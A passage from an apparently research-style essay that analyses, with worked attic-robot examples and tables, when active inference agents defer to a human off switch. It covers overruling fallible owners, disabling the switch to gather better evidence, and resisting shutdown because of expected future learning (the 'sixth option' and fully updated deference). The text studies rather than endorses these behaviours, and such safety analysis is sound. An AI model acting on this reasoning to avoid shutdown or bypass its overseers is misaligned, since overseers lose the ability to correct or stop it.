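The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what she will decide, and the second is the part of that uncertainty due to her mistakes. At $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$ she approves 74% of the time, so $I = 0.573 - 0.500 = 0.073$ nats.

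The incentive to defer is now

$$\Delta = \lambda\,\big[r - \max(p,\,1-p)\big] + I.$$

A plain utility maximiser has the same incentive to defer, but without the information term $I$. If the owner is right 80% of the time, the maximiser defers until its own confidence passes 0.80, while the active inference robot with λ = 1 defers until its confidence reaches about 0.88. At $p = 0.85$, for example, the active inference robot waits, because acting scores 0.70 and waiting scores 0.75 (0.65 for the expected payoff plus 0.10 for the information).

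In that example, the extra deference lowers the owner's expected payoff by 0.05, and the robot gets information that it cannot use, since the game ends there. The bonus also depends on her reliability. Her choice fully reveals what she wants if she never errs, but it conveys nothing if she decides by tossing a coin, so the robot then gets no epistemic value from waiting for her.

Epistemic value also gives the robot a reason to hear the owner's decision, but no reason to obey it. At $p = 0.85$, a refusal would lower the robot's confidence to 0.59, so it would still think the box should go. The same is true from 0.80 to 0.88, where the robot leaves the switch alone because this is its only way to learn what she thinks. If it could ask and then decide for itself, that option would score 0.80, compared with 0.75 for deferring, and it would ignore her refusals. Neth's distinction between learning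 and deferring therefore matters more for an active inference agent, which has an additional reason to learn.

A designer also has to decide whether to count what the robot learns as it is switched off. At $p = 0.9$, 0.043 of the 0.073 nats come from the possibility that the owner presses the switch. If the designer counts only what the robot learns while it keeps running, the robot stops deferring at a confidence of about 0.84 instead of 0.88.

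### If the robot sees the result

Now suppose the owner is standing in the attic and the robot can see from her reaction whether it did the right thing. By acting, the robot then learns exactly what she wanted. That information is worth $h(p)$, the robot's entire uncertainty, which is 0.325 nats at $p = 0.9$.

Waiting yields less. If she approves, the robot acts and sees the result, so it again learns everything. But if she switches it off, it learns only that she refused, and she might have refused by mistake. At $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$ she refuses 26% of the time. A refusal leaves the robot 69% confident that the box should have gone, which is 0.62 nats of remaining uncertainty. Waiting therefore yields $0.26 \times 0.62 = 0.16$ nats less than acting. In general, the incentive to wait instead of acting is

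$$\lambda(r-p) - \Pr(\text{refusal})\;h\big(\Pr(\text{wants it gone}\mid\text{refusal})\big).$$

The epistemic contribution has changed sign because the robot can now learn from the result of acting. When the result was hidden, the owner's decision was the only evidence the robot could get, so the epistemic contribution favoured asking her. A visible result is better evidence than her decision, and the robot would not see it if she refused. The table compares waiting with acting for λ = 1 and an owner who is right 80% of the time. Positive numbers mean that the robot waits.

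| Confidence $p$ | Plain utility maximiser | Active inference, result hidden | Active inference, result visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.15 |
| 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.26 |

The robot that sees results stops deferring at a confidence of about 0.54, far lower than the utility maximiser's threshold. At 0.7, it throws out the box without asking, even though it knows that the owner's judgment is better than its own. With nobody to ask, it prefers acting to shutting down at any confidence above 0.23, so it would throw out a box that it thought she probably wanted to keep, just to find out whether she did.

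People's reactions are usually neither invisible nor perfectly clear. Suppose the owner's reaction afterwards shows what she really wanted with some accuracy, and that its errors are independent of her errors when deciding. At $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, acting is more informative than waiting once that accuracy exceeds about 83%. Roughly, curiosity leads the robot to act if the owner is a better judge of the action afterwards than beforehand, and to wait otherwise. This is not reassuring, because people often find it easier to say whether they like something once they have seen it.

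Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch to use that source. The warning applies to agents that minimise the most common form of expected free energy, because they can learn from the action itself. Their preferences are about what they observe, such as a satisfied owner, so their models normally include seeing whether she is satisfied after they act. The argument that active inference agents will be inclined to ask before acting therefore depends on leaving this observation out of the model, a choice that their usual definition does not favour.

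The gap disappears if a refusal is as informative as the result of acting. An owner who never errs leaves no doubt when she refuses, so the robot has nothing extra to learn by acting. The same is true if she explains her refusal well enough to settle the question. In both cases, curiosity no longer affects the choice between waiting and acting.

### Planning as if nothing will be learned

The robot in the off-switch game moves only once. Wei analyses a different problem, which arises when an agent can ask a question and use the answer later. Standard active inference compares fixed sequences of actions. To score a sequence, the agent predicts its future belief by averaging over everything it might observe, as if it were going to carry out the whole sequence without observing anything. Control engineers call this open-loop planning. A closed-loop planner works out a separate belief for each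 possible observation and chooses its next action based on that belief.

Suppose the attic robot is 70% confident, λ is 1, and it may ask its owner, who is right 90% of the time, before deciding for itself. Asking and following her answer is worth 0.6, while throwing the box out immediately is worth 0.4, so asking adds 0.2. An open-loop planner leaves out this gain because it compares fixed sequences of actions, which don't change with her answer. "Ask, then throw the box out" is worth 0.4 on average and "ask, then keep it" is worth 0, so asking appears to add nothing.

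Epistemic value adds 0.32 nats for the answer, so the robot asks when it otherwise would not. This bonus measures how much uncertainty the answer removes, not how useful the answer is. With λ = 1, the bonus is larger than the true benefit of 0.2. If the stakes were three times as high, the true benefit would be 0.6, and the bonus, still 0.32, would be too small.

An agent that plans open-loop can assign pragmatic value to deferring even when it assigns none to asking a question. When the robot waits, the owner makes the choice that depends on what she wants, and the robot only has to predict the outcome. Its prediction already includes her tendency to stop bad actions, so the robot assigns waiting the full pragmatic value of $\lambda(p+r-1)$.

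Wei puts a limit on how much reward these shortcuts can cost. Regret is the difference between the reward that an optimal Bayesian planner would collect and what the agent collects. Let δ be the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay, so that the agent effectively looks $1/(1-\delta)$ steps ahead. For an open-loop agent without epistemic value, the bound is

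$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta} + \frac{(C+1)\,\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\delta)^2}\,\bar I.$$

Here $\bar I$ is the average information per step that the optimal planner would gain, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. The quantity ε measures how bad the optimal planner's choices look by the agent's own scoring, and $C$ limits how far the situations the agent gets into differ from those the optimal planner gets into. For an agent that minimises expected free energy, the bound is lower by

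$$\frac{C+1}{1-\delta}\,\bar I.$$

Epistemic value reduces the regret bound modestly. If δ is 0.9 and $R_{\max}$ is 1, the information term in the open-loop bound is $90(C+1)\bar I$, and epistemic value subtracts $10(C+1)\bar I$, or one ninth of it. This fraction shrinks with a longer horizon or larger rewards. A smaller regret bound also doesn't prove that the agent loses less reward in any particular task, since both bounds describe the worst case.

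The result depends on how the designer sets the preferences. Wei assumes that, on average, an observation increases expected reward by at least as much as it reduces the epistemic value of later observations. Otherwise, information gathering could distract the agent from its task. To meet this assumption in practice, the designer chooses a high enough λ, which lowers the weight of information relative to reward.

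The proof also assumes that the agent gains at least 2 nats at every step. An agent would need at least eight equally likely hypotheses to gain that much from one observation, and the attic robot has only two. The theorem therefore does not cover the off-switch game. It is useful here because it explains what the epistemic term does for an agent that plans several steps ahead.

### When active inference maximises reward

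*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* identifies the conditions under which minimising expected free energy and maximising reward lead to the same actions. It sets the log preference for each state to a multiple of its reward. As that multiple grows without limit, the preference distribution puts all its weight on the states with the highest reward. The paper's version of expected free energy has preferences over states and a bonus for unpredictable future states, so its formula differs from the three scores above. In the limit, the difference affects only how ties are broken.

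If the agent knows how its world works and infers hidden states exactly, standard active inference maximises reward when it plans one step ahead, but is not guaranteed to over longer horizons. An optimal planner works backwards from the last step to find the best action for every situation that might arise. The standard scheme instead evaluates whole sequences of actions fixed in advance, including later actions that the agent would abandon after seeing the results of earlier ones.

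The robot in the off-switch game makes only one decision, so the one-step result applies. As λ grows, the limited information in the owner's decision becomes negligible next to the payoffs, and the robot returns to comparing $r$ with $\max(p, 1-p)$. The preference for unpredictable futures then helps the owner only when the payoffs are exactly equal. For example, if $p$ and $r$ are both 0.8, acting and waiting have the same expected payoff, and under this version of expected free energy the robot waits because the owner's decision adds another way for events to turn out.

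### Sophisticated inference

Friston and colleagues developed sophisticated inference to remove the open-loop restriction. A standard agent considers what would happen if it took an action. A sophisticated agent also considers what it would then believe, and what it would do next given that belief. If $b$ is its current belief and $b_o$ is its belief after observation $o$, the score of an action is

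$$G(a \mid b) = G_{\text{now}}(a \mid b) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\min_{a'} G(a' \mid b_o)\Big].$$

The second term is the average score of the best next action after each possible observation. This form assumes the agent always picks the best-scoring action, whereas the original scheme averages over the actions it is likely to take. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that the form above maximises reward over any finite horizon, in the same limit of unboundedly strong preferences and exact inference.

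Friston and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated rat in a T-maze with a shock in the unrewarded arm and a cue that was right 95% of the time. At first, the rat visited the cue whether it planned one move ahead or two. The researchers then made the cue mildly unpleasant. The rat that planned one move ahead stayed at the start for the whole experiment, so it avoided the shocks but never got the reward. The rat that planned two moves ahead kept visiting the cue until trial 12, by which time it had learned that the reward was always on the left.

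If asking a human carries a small penalty, an agent that plans only one move ahead may likewise never ask, even though the answer would help it later. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sophistication, because the two rats also differed in how far ahead they looked.

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends this kind of planning to several agents. The search alternates between the planner's own actions and those it expects from another agent. Waiting at an off switch has the same structure, because the robot proposes an action, the owner decides whether to allow it, and the robot then proceeds or stops.

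Searching every branch of such a tree takes too much computation, so Friston and colleagues ended the search along any path whose predicted probability fell below 1/16. This could be dangerous in an off-switch game. Suppose the robot is 95% confident that its owner wants it to act, and she never errs. The probability that she refuses is then 5%, which is below the cutoff, so the search would drop that branch. But that is the only branch in which waiting does better than acting, because there she prevents a mistake. The robot would therefore see no benefit in waiting, although the correct calculation still favours it.

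An agent using sophisticated inference already counts the full value of information for its later choices. The epistemic term adds to that value and, as Wei points out, may lead the agent to gather too much information.

Cooper and Velasquez measured this effect. They studied problems in which an agent can run tests, each with a penalty, before making a final choice. They proved that a sophisticated agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser that also receives one unit of reward per nat of information. One of their problems has the attic's payoffs, +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Each test is right 75% of the time and subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

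| Agent | Tests per episode | Correct choices | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 3.22 | 90.5% | 0.49 |
| Expected free energy | 5.55 | 97.1% | 0.39 |

If the tests were questions to a human, she would answer over 70% more of them and see fewer mistakes, but the time spent on questions would outweigh the benefit. She might still prefer this if the stated payoffs understate how much mistakes hurt her.

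The results were better when the agent had to choose between tests and errors carried larger penalties. In a diagnosis task with four possible conditions and two kinds of test, the expected free energy agent was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the reward maximiser, and earned more reward. The epistemic term helped it decide which test to run. An agent that could ask its human many different questions might benefit in the same way.

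Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference removes the need to tune λ, the weight an agent gives to information, because the theory fixes it at 1, but their own evidence is mixed. In 100 randomly generated two-state problems, λ = 1 was close to the best choice in only 9% of cases when the agent planned one step ahead, and in 32% when it planned three. The effect of λ also depends on the units of reward. They enter rewards directly as nats, so multiplying every reward and cost by ten would leave the problem unchanged for a reward maximiser but make information count for a tenth as much, relative to reward, for the active inference agent. The designer therefore still has to choose λ.

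## What happens to deference as the uncertainty runs out?

The attic robot has less reason to wait for its owner as its confidence $p$ approaches one, and no reason at $p = 1$. How soon it stops waiting depends on how often the owner errs and whether waiting carries a penalty. As before, the attic robot's numbers follow from the definitions, not from published work.

### The last percent of doubt

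Suppose that the owner never errs and that the robot will not see the result of its action. With $r = 1$ and $p$ above one half, the incentive to defer becomes

$$\Delta = \lambda(1-p) + h(p).$$

The first term is the practical value of asking, and the second is the epistemic value. Their sum is $0.01\lambda + 0.056$ at $p = 0.99$ and $0.001\lambda + 0.008$ at $p = 0.999$. The table uses λ = 1 and also shows the total after subtracting a penalty of 0.02 for waiting.

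| Confidence $p$ | Practical value | Epistemic value | Δ | Δ with waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.405 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.009 | −0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.020 |

When the robot's doubt falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the practical value also falls tenfold, but the epistemic value falls only about sevenfold, because the robot learns more from a refusal when it is more confident (4.6 nats at 99% confidence and 6.9 nats at 99.9%). The epistemic value still goes to zero, because the information from a refusal grows only logarithmically as refusals become rarer, while the chance of a refusal falls in proportion to the doubt.

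With the penalty for waiting, the robot stops deferring at a confidence of about 99.75%, compared with 98% if it had no curiosity. That difference amounts to very little evidence. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and asks the owner's relatives, each of whom independently knows her wishes nine times in ten. Two relatives who agree bring its confidence to 98.8%, and a third who agrees brings it to 99.9%, so curiosity keeps the robot deferring only until it has heard from one more relative. If the robot can see the result of acting, curiosity no longer gives it a reason to wait for an owner who never errs, and even this extra deference disappears.

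Higher stakes also prolong deference by less than one might expect. If throwing out papers the owner wanted were a thousand times worse, the robot would defer until it was about 99.998% confident, which would take five agreeing relatives instead of three.

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) proves two general stopping rules for an agent that can ask a question before it acts. If the agent values information for its own sake, it should ask exactly when the expected information exceeds the cost of the question. If it values only better decisions, it should ask exactly when the answer is expected to reduce its losses by more than that cost. The rules can give different results. If free to do so, the attic robot with 95% confidence would overrule an owner who is right 90% of the time. Her answer is still expected to provide 0.08 nats of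 information, so the robot asks under the first rule if the question costs less than that, but never asks under the second. Under both rules, an agent facing any fixed cost per question stops asking before it is certain.

### When the owner can err

If the owner is fallible, waiting becomes strictly worse than acting once the agent is certain, even if there is no penalty for waiting. At $p = 1$ the agent learns nothing from her decision, so its incentive to wait is $-\lambda(1-r)$. This result is the active inference counterpart of Corollary 1 of the off-switch game.

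The robot reaches that point gradually. If λ is 1 and the owner is right 90% of the time, the robot stops deferring once its confidence reaches about 96%. If the owner is right 99% of the time, it keeps deferring until its confidence reaches about 99.8%.

The robot's curiosity also fades faster if its owner makes mistakes. Any refusal from her could be a mistake, so the robot can learn only so much from it, whereas a refusal from an owner who never errs settles the question, however surprising it is. With an owner who is right 90% of the time, the information in her decision falls about tenfold, from 0.017 nats at 99% confidence to 0.0018 at 99.9%. The slow fade in the table above depends on the owner never making mistakes.

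### Uncertainty that no observation can resolve

A robot can also lose its reason to defer while it is still unsure. Suppose nobody can reach the owner, her relatives have nothing to add, and the robot remains 70% confident that she wanted the box gone. A stranger who knows nothing about her wishes holds the off switch and would press it half the time. Waiting for the stranger scores $0.2\lambda$ and yields no information, while acting scores $0.4\lambda$, so the robot acts.

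A robot that expects an action to be worth 0.4 on average, but cannot learn more about its worth, makes the same choice as a robot that is certain the action is worth 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that any reward-maximising agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible reward functions were its fixed goal. An active inference agent does the same, because its epistemic value counts only information it could gain from an observation.

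A robot that averages over its doubt can still be cautious. Suppose it could scan the papers before throwing them out, which is worth 0.5 whatever the owner wanted. At 70% confidence it would scan them, while a robot sure that she wanted the box gone would throw them out unscanned. Lasting doubt can therefore make the robot hedge, but it does not make it consult anyone. A designer who hopes to keep an agent deferential by leaving it permanently unsure of something needs the human's decisions to give the agent information about that thing.

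In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) deliberately build a similar limit into an active inference agent. Their controller lowers the weight on information as the agent's uncertainty approaches a floor. The designer sets this floor either to zero or to the amount of uncertainty that no observation can remove. At the floor, the weight reaches its minimum even if the agent is still unsure.

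### Do the agent's beliefs reach the truth?

Bayesian updating on fallible evidence never brings confidence to exactly one, but it can come arbitrarily close. A separate question is whether the agent becomes confident of the right answer. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, give conditions under which an agent that minimises expected free energy does. Their agent chooses among a discrete set of hypotheses and multiplies the value of information by a curiosity weight, written κ here, which plays the part of 1/λ. The theorem has three conditions:

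- The agent's initial uncertainty $H_0$ is finite.
- The wrong hypotheses predict worse outcomes than the true one, by at least $A$ on average.
- Curiosity is strong enough that, for at least one available action, κ times the expected information is no less than the expected penalty.

The expected probability on wrong hypotheses then falls to ε or below within

$$T = \frac{\kappa H_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

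steps. For an agent that starts at even odds between two hypotheses, with κ = 1, $A = 0.5$ and ε = 1%, this gives 139 steps. The bound is loose, since three agreeing relatives took the attic robot further than that. In small simulations, beliefs settled on the truth faster when the prior was more accurate, and they stalled when the observations did not separate the hypotheses well enough.

The second condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the owner wants to keep the box, but the robot leans towards throwing it out. The predicted outcome of throwing it out is better under the wrong hypothesis than under the true one, so the condition fails for that action. The robot might still learn the truth, for instance by seeing the owner's reaction, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

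The third condition fails when each question carries a fixed penalty. As the agent has less left to learn, the curiosity needed to outweigh that penalty grows without limit. With κ = 1, a penalty of 0.02 per question and answers that are right 90% of the time, the attic robot stops asking for good at about 98.8% confidence. If it is well calibrated, it will be wrong about one time in 80.

When all three conditions hold, the agent becomes nearly certain of the truth and no longer has a reason to defer. The curiosity that leads it to consult people also helps make it nearly certain.

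### Does the agent ask less as it learns?

No published experiment appears to measure how often an active inference agent consults a person about her preferences as it learns them. The closest is *AIDA* (2022), which describes an agent that tunes a hearing aid. When a user cannot follow a conversation, she taps her watch and the agent proposes new settings. It learns what she likes from her positive and negative ratings and chooses each proposal using expected free energy.

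*AIDA* tested the agent on a simulated user with one ideal combination of two settings. In the run the paper examines closely, the agent explored until it received its first positive rating on trial 16, then refined its proposals, and from trial 41 mostly repeated what it knew to work. In 66 of 80 runs, each 80 trials long, the agent found settings that the user liked. The first positive rating in those runs took 37.8 trials on average.

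The agent placed less value on information as these runs went on, but the simulated user still rated every trial. In the intended product, the user decides when to give feedback, so any decline in ratings would come from her having less to complain about. If she keeps requesting changes, it resumes exploring near the best settings. The researchers did not test the agent on real hearing-aid users. *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (2026) presents a successor, AIDA-2, but its first priorities for future work still include finding a way of interacting that users would accept.

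Dutta and colleagues let an agent ask a simulated user up to three questions before it writes a product description. The user has hidden preferences about tone, length and format, and always answers truthfully. Successive questions take 24, 48 and 72 tokens (the units of text that language models process), and the agent stops asking when the uncertainty it could remove per token falls below a threshold. On 24 held-out tasks, a tuned version limited to two questions met the automatic checker's requirements 37.5% of the time, compared with 4% for an agent that asked nothing.

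The agent stops asking because each question carries a larger penalty than the one before, not because it has run out of things to learn. The three preferences are independent, so an answer about tone leaves the agent just as unsure about format. After the last answer, the agent writes the description and the user has no chance to stop it, so the experiment tests asking rather than deference.

In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li and colleagues had an agent learn a simulated decision-maker's preferences by asking which of two designs was better. In a power-grid task, valuing information about those preferences raised the average score of the best design found from −1.95 to 5.92. However, the agent asked one question in every round and the researchers kept its curiosity fixed, so neither its rate of questions nor its curiosity could fall as it learned.

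The clearest decline in questioning comes from an experiment with real people, although it measured their knowledge rather than their preferences. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, gave trivia questions to 200 participants and stopped questioning each one when no remaining question was expected to yield enough information. Participants answered 9.9 of the 15 questions on average. The first participants answered nearly all of them, and later ones answered fewer because the system had learned how hard each question was. In a simulation using answers from people who had completed the full set, the method kept 96% of the information with 37% fewer questions. The system had no preferences about the answers, so the result shows that an agent driven only by curiosity stops asking once there is little left to find out.

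*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes a more abrupt change. A simulated agent has to work out which of 81 rules governs a game with coloured balls. It starts with no preference about being right or wrong, so it makes some choices to see what happens. Once it is confident enough in one rule, it commits to it, adopts definite preferences and stops making mistakes. If a designer applied this scheme to human preferences, the agent would switch from asking to acting in a single step, when its confidence reached a level chosen in advance.

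### Obedience over repeated orders

The off-switch game has one round, so it cannot show deference declining as a robot learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a version with many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot then does what it judges best. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, and the robot infers them from her orders. She makes errors, and the probability that she orders an action is proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $Q$ is the action's value. This extends the off-switch game's error curve to many actions. In the simplified game that Milli and colleagues analyse, the robot's action in one round does not affect the next.

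They measure obedience, which is the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys. They prove three theorems for a robot with a correct model:

- The best robot acts on the average of its belief about the weights. Its expected reward is at least that of an always-obedient robot in every round, and the two earn the same only if it always obeys too (Theorem 1).
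- If a robot's estimate of the weights converges to the truth, its advantage converges to the most that anyone could gain by correcting the human's errors. Its obedience converges to the probability that her order is optimal (Theorem 2).
- The best robot always obeys if and only if the human never errs (Theorem 3).

The third theorem holds because each order from a perfect human, including the latest, rules out all weights under which that order would be a mistake. The ordered action is therefore best under all the weights the robot still considers possible.

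These results also hold for active inference if the robot sees the orders but not the results of its actions. The orders arrive whatever the robot does, so every action has the same epistemic value and curiosity does not affect which one the robot chooses.

In their simulation, the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, β was 2, and the weights and features came from normal distributions. The robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. When the human was more erratic, the robot had more to gain in the long run but learned more slowly from her orders.

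The robot in the simulation used the weights that made the human's past orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a human of this kind, no other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more likely to obey the human's first order. A designer can therefore make a robot more obedient at the start by choosing how it learns, but every method that finds the true weights eventually produces the same level of obedience.

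Certainty reduces obedience in this game less than it reduces deference in the off-switch game. If the owner is right 90% of the time, a robot that knows exactly what she wants still follows 90% of her orders, because it hears each order before deciding and ignores only the mistakes. In the off-switch game, the same robot never waits for her, because it has to make that choice before it hears from her.

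### Is the loss harmless if the robot is right?

A robot that knows exactly what its owner wants overrules her only when she is mistaken, so she is better off than if it had obeyed. This is the strongest argument for accepting the loss of deference, and Milli and colleagues favour robots that decide for themselves in the long term. They add that a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly contain errors, which a later section discusses.

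Even with a correct model, the argument holds only once the robot has finished learning. If the robot is 95% confident and overrules a refusal from an owner who is right 90% of the time, there is about a 32% chance that she was right to refuse. The robot's confidence matches the evidence, and it does better on average than if it obeyed, but she still loses papers she had told it to keep.

The owner may also know facts that the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a reason to keep an off switch even for a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly. Suppose the robot is certain that she wants her old bank statements gone, but only she knows that a will is among them. A robot that allows for this is less sure about the box than about her preferences, so it still has a reason to wait. The calculations above apply to a robot that is certain the action is good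 for her, so it must be sure of the relevant facts as well as her preferences.

The human also cannot distinguish a robot that bypasses her because it knows what she wants from one that is mistakenly certain, and the first can become the second if her preferences change. She wants an off switch because she has doubts about the robot, but its calculation does not include those doubts. Once it has learned her preferences correctly, it therefore has no reason to defer, even though she still has reason to want it to.

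## Would the agent avoid shutdown now because it expects to learn later?

An agent that plans ahead may stop deferring well before it is sure what people want. If it expects to find out later, it can already conclude that it will do better if it is still running then. This is the most troubling part of the objection called fully updated deference, which holds that an agent has no further reason to defer once it has learned all it can about human values. The standard statement of the objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment.

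### Three possible goals and six options

In the entry's example, an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, only one of which is right. No outcome is close to the best possible under all three, so no compromise would satisfy them all. The AI also believes that the humans' own efforts would do fairly well under whichever function is right.

Suppose the AI comes to favour $U_1$, starts pursuing it, and then sees its programmers heading for the off switch. People who wanted $U_1$ would not do this, so the AI rules it out and gives even odds to $U_2$ and $U_3$. It has five options:

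- continue with $U_1$;
- switch to $U_2$;
- switch to $U_3$;
- pursue the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$;
- shut down and let the humans pursue their own aims.

Let $u_{\text{mix}}$ be the best outcome the AI can reach by pursuing the average, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the outcomes the humans would reach if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. The AI prefers to shut down when

$$\tfrac12 U_2(u_{\text{mix}}) + \tfrac12 U_3(u_{\text{mix}}) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3).$$

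The left side can be low because the AI must settle on one outcome without knowing which function is right, while the humans know what to aim for. Suppose a robot is converting an attic into an office when the owner reaches for its switch, and it concludes that she wants either a studio or a guest room, with equal probability. Building the right room is worth 1, the wrong room 0, and a room split between the two uses 0.5. If she finished the job herself, the result would be worth 0.7. The robot's best guess is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the split room, so it shuts down, even though it would do better than her if it knew which room she wanted. If a split room were worth 0.8, it would keep working. Arbital gives a similar exception, in which an AI unsure whether the right goal is paperclips or staples could fill the universe with half of each.

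The sixth option is to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible, and then pursue the goal that the evidence supports. If the robot can find out for certain which room the owner wants, this option is worth 1, which is more than 0.7. If its evidence is right only 80% of the time, the option is still worth 0.8. The robot was willing to shut down because it believed that the owner knew which room was right, and the same belief gives it a reason to stay on and ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left this possibility to later work.

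### Acting now on beliefs expected later

Arbital also makes the stronger claim that an agent able to foresee its final beliefs behaves from the start as if it already held them. Under Bayes' rule, an agent cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because it would then have grounds to move it already. If people can predict that an AI will want to run things without human interference once it has seen all the evidence, an AI that predicts at least as well as they do can foresee this too, so it should want the same thing now. It will then be as corrigible or incorrigible as an AI that had its final goal from the beginning.

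This argument is more convincing about shutdown than about the rest of the agent's behaviour. At 90% confidence, the robot with the box of old papers expects complete evidence to raise its confidence to 1 nine times in ten and lower it to 0 otherwise, which averages out at 0.9. It can foresee that it will be sure, but not what it will be sure of, so it has no reason to throw the box out early. But whichever way the evidence turns out, it does at least as well by staying on, so it can resist shutdown today.

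*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that suggests the same conclusion. It applies to agents that plan by working backwards from their later choices and do not care about tampering with a shutdown button as such. Under some further conditions on its preferences, such an agent reliably prevents the button press if it prefers what it expects to get when nobody presses the button. Future learning can give an uncertain agent this preference by raising what it expects to get from continuing to run.

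### Why hiding human values does not help

A designer might try to remove the sixth option by making the AI believe that no observation can show which goal is right. Arbital argues that this also removes the AI's reason to defer. The AI defers because it thinks people act differently depending on which goal is right, and if they do, it can learn the right goal by watching them.

In the attic example, both effects depend on the owner's reliability $r$. If $r$ is above one half, the robot can learn from her decision. At exactly one half, it can't learn from her decision and has no reason to wait for it. So the designer cannot hide the owner's wishes from the robot and still give it a reason to trust her decision.

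People's behaviour might also reveal nothing because it serves all the remaining goals at once. The owner might put a desk and a folding bed in the attic whether she wanted a studio or a guest room. But if one room can serve both purposes well, the better builder can probably build a better one. It doesn't help if no observation could resolve the uncertainty either, because the agent then acts on its average estimate.

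### The sixth option in expected free energy

No published work appears to score the sixth option in active inference terms, so the following figures come from the definitions above. Suppose the robot with the box of papers can disable its switch and then read a letter that states for certain what the owner wants. Reading the letter carries no penalty. The robot then throws the box out or leaves it alone. All plans cover the same number of steps, and the robot does not see the owner's reaction.

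The owner gets +1 if she wanted the box gone, which has probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. The letter removes all of the robot's uncertainty, which is worth $h(p)$ nats. The option therefore scores $\lambda p + h(p)$. Waiting scores $\lambda(p+r-1) + I$, where $I$ is the information in her decision. Staying on to learn beats waiting by

$$\lambda(1-r) + \big[h(p) - I\big].$$

The first term is the expected loss from the owner's mistakes, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain after her decision. Neither can be negative. At $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, the advantage is $0.2\lambda + 0.25$ nats. The table uses λ = 1 and the same reliability.

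| Confidence $p$ | Waiting for the owner | Staying on to learn | Advantage | Advantage without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

When better evidence is available elsewhere, the active inference robot's incentive to disable its owner's switch is strongest at even odds, because it then knows least about her and has the most to learn. A plain utility maximiser's incentive is the same at every level of confidence.

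If the owner never errs, both terms are zero and the robot is indifferent to tampering, so any small penalty would prevent it. This depends on the robot having no better option than stopping when the action is bad, as in the off-switch game. In the attic conversion, the robot could still build a better room than the owner, so it would prefer to stay on even if she never erred.

The advantage also depends on the robot having a more reliable source than the owner. Suppose that source is a relative instead of a letter, and the relative is right with probability $q$. If $q$ is higher than the robot's own confidence, the practical part of the advantage becomes $\lambda(q-r)$. If the robot is 70% confident and the relative is right 90% of the time, the sixth option has an advantage of $0.1\lambda + 0.15$ nats over waiting for the owner. If the relative is less reliable than the owner, the robot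 does better to wait.

### A switched-off agent learns nothing more

As Neth points out, the theorem that free information never hurts assumes that learning leaves the agent's options unchanged. A refusal from the owner violates this assumption, because it gives the robot information but prevents it from doing or learning anything afterwards. An active inference agent would count the lost learning against shutdown even if that learning would have had no practical use.

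Suppose the robot has more jobs ahead of it. Each raises a yes-or-no question about the owner's wishes, at even odds, which the robot will be able to answer if it is still running. Each answer is worth 0.69 nats, and $F$ is their total. If shutdown is permanent and the result of the present job stays hidden, the incentive to wait instead of acting is

$$\lambda(r-p) + I - \Pr(\text{refusal})\,F.$$

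At $p = 0.5$, $r = 0.9$ and λ = 1, this is $0.4 + 0.37 - 0.5F$. The robot waits if it expects two later questions, but acts without asking if it expects three. Yet in the original game, a robot has one of its strongest reasons to defer when the odds are even and its owner is reliable.

The same term weakens a natural reply to Arbital, which is that people who switch off an AI could correct it and restart it rather than carry on without it. Suppose a corrected robot would build the right room 95% of the time, while the present one, if left on, would learn which room is right 90% of the time. A reward maximiser lets the owner shut it down, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. For an active inference robot, staying on adds 0.37 nats of epistemic value. What the corrected robot would learn does not count, because epistemic value measures changes in the agent's own beliefs. The active inference robot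 therefore accepts shutdown only if λ is above about 7.4.

A designer could avoid the problem by having the agent plan no further than the present job, which makes $F$ zero. The incentive also fades as the agent learns. A fully updated agent has nothing left to learn by staying on, but it still has the practical advantage of $\lambda(1-r)$ from bypassing an owner who makes mistakes.

### Which planners can find the sixth option

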